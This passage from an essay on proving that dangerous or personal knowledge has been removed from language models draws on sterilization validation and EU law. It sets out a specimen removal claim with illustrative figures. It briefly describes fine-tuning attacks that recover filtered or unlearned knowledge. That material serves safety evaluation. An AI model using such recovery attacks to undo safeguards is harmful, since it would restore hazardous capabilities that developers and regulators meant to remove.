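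The precedent from sterilization does not support releasing a model on process records alone after either filtering or unlearning. Filtering has the better records, but it corresponds to aseptic processing, and the European rules do not let aseptic manufacturers skip the sterility test. Unlearning corresponds to a killing step, after which regulators do allow release on process records (parametric release), but nobody has measured unlearning's kill rate well enough to justify this.

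In a passage that Lambert and colleagues quote, USP says that following aseptic processing with terminal sterilization gives better control and allows gentler sterilization. A developer might likewise filter documents first and then use milder unlearning, with less damage to the model's other abilities. The evidence so far is discouraging for simple combinations. When Glarou and Jaggi added RMU to document filtering, the treatment was still easy to undo.

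### What regulators ask for now

No regulator appears to require a numerical probability that a model has lost certain knowledge. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring removal, though it does not use the word. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) identifies six uses of unlearning that might help meet duties under the Act, including reducing bias, defending against attacks that extract confidential data, and respecting copyright.

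Some of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Their providers must reduce risks as far as technically feasible, until the remaining risk is acceptable, and must protect the system against data poisoning and confidentiality attacks. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

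The Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, already apply. Providers need a policy for complying with copyright law, including rightsholders' requests to exclude their works from data mining. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risk". An early draft of the accompanying code of practice listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among those risks.

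Process records would answer some of these demands better than others:

- **Data quality in high-risk systems.** Article 10 of the Act regulates the datasets themselves. Marino and colleagues read it as a duty that a provider has to meet in the data, so that no amount of later unlearning cures a breach. They say they would like lawmakers or courts to confirm this. If they are right, filter records are the natural evidence and unlearning logs are irrelevant.
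- **Copyright.** A document list with sources and fingerprints shows directly whether a work from an opted-out website entered training. It will miss copies of the work that came from elsewhere under another name, unless the developer also searches the text.
- **Documentation.** Annex XI of the Act asks providers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected and filtered it. A developer that keeps the records in the table above would have most of this already.
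- **Systemic risk.** Filtering could count as a mitigation, but the duty concerns what the model can do. Records that a filter worked as intended do not settle this, because nobody has established how much knowledge a given amount of leftover text produces.

EU data protection law applies its standard for anonymity to the finished model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, gave an opinion on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood that somebody could extract a person's data from the model, or obtain it through ordinary questions, has to be "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board set no numerical threshold. It told authorities to look at how the developer chose and prepared its data, as well as at tests against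 attacks, and said that a developer without adequate documentation may be in breach for that reason.

That combination resembles the European approach to sterile medicines, where design comes first and testing supports it. If the records show that a person's data never entered training, the model cannot have memorized it, although it might still guess some details. If the data was used in training and the developer later applied unlearning, the training log is weak evidence of how likely extraction is, so the case depends on attack tests.

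Enforcement has given little guidance so far. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court later set the decision aside, according to Xu and colleagues. Marino and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether unlearning can satisfy the right to erasure.

### A specimen claim

Anyone claiming removal should set the pass marks before testing begins. Xu and colleagues require a maximum for what remains of the target, a minimum for the abilities the model should keep, and a maximum for unintended changes. In their scheme, a claim cannot pass if it fails an inspection, and it is unsupported if an inspection is missing. This distinction helps an assessor because developers are more likely to leave out an inspection than to report that it failed.

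The claim below follows that advice for a filtered model with 8 billion parameters. Its wording is a suggestion, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker who trains the model on some facts from the forget domain can recover at most 0.24% of the other facts, out of those that an unfiltered model would know. |
| Scope | The weights file with the fingerprint in Annex A, for the topics in Annex B. The claim does not cover search tools, documents in the prompt, training on the missing facts themselves, or facts that a never-trained model could infer. |
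| Process record | The filter processed all 500 billion tokens before training and let through none of 30,000 labelled documents. It therefore misses less than 0.01% of forget-domain text (95% confidence). |
| Measured range | Three models with 1 billion parameters, for which the developer left in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the forget-domain text. Attackers recovered 30%, 6% and 1.2% of the facts. |
| Extrapolated range | From 0.1% of the text left in to 0.01%, and from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion. |
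| Test of the released model | After the same attack, 25.4% on 5,000 four-option questions. An earlier unfiltered model of the same size scored 75%. |
| Limits on side effects | General ability within one point of the earlier model on a broad exam. |
| Assumptions | The labelled documents are as hard to detect as the real ones. The trend continues for one more tenfold step and holds in larger models. No forget-domain text entered after filtering. |
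| Doubt | The developer sees a 10% chance that at least one assumption is wrong. |

In the measured range, each tenfold cut in leftover text reduces the recovered facts to a fifth, so one more tenfold cut would reduce them from 1.2% to 0.24%. The extrapolation ends there, in line with von Woedtke and Kramer's rule of extrapolating by only one log for processes without a proven straight line. An assessor who rejects the extrapolation can still use the test of the released model. At 95% confidence, the released model scores at most 1.4 points above chance, compared with 50 points for the unfiltered model, so that attack can recover at most 2.8% of the knowledge.

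A target of 10⁻⁶ would make no sense here. On the same trend, the filter could miss only about one forget-domain token in 700 million, and this training text contained 500 million of them. The filter would have to leave less than one token, so a developer who quoted 10⁻⁶ would be describing a model trained on no text about the subject.

The claim also needs a list of events that end it until the developer has validated the process again:

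- a change to the filter, its threshold or the examples used to build it;
- a new source of data, or training text written by another AI model;
- more than twice as many parameters or training tokens as in the validated model;
- any further training, merging or compression of the released weights;
- a newly discovered type of document that the filter misses, or an attack that recovers more than the claim allows;
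- twelve months without a new validation.

The fifth event also affects claims about earlier models. If the filter turns out to miss documents in a particular language, the developer has to reopen the claims for all earlier models that used the filter, as a manufacturer does for earlier batches after finding a faulty thermometer.

Developers update models constantly, and a full validation after every small update would be expensive. McDonnell and Dauria describe an American approach that could help, the predetermined change control plan. A device maker lists the changes it expects to make, how it will validate each one, and how it will assess the effect, so that the regulator can agree in advance. A model developer could propose, for instance, that further training on text that has passed the same filter needs only the attack test, not a new set of small models.

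The developer can apply these triggers only to copies it controls. For downloaded weights, the claim covers only the original file, and anyone with a copy can calculate its fingerprint to check whether it matches that file.
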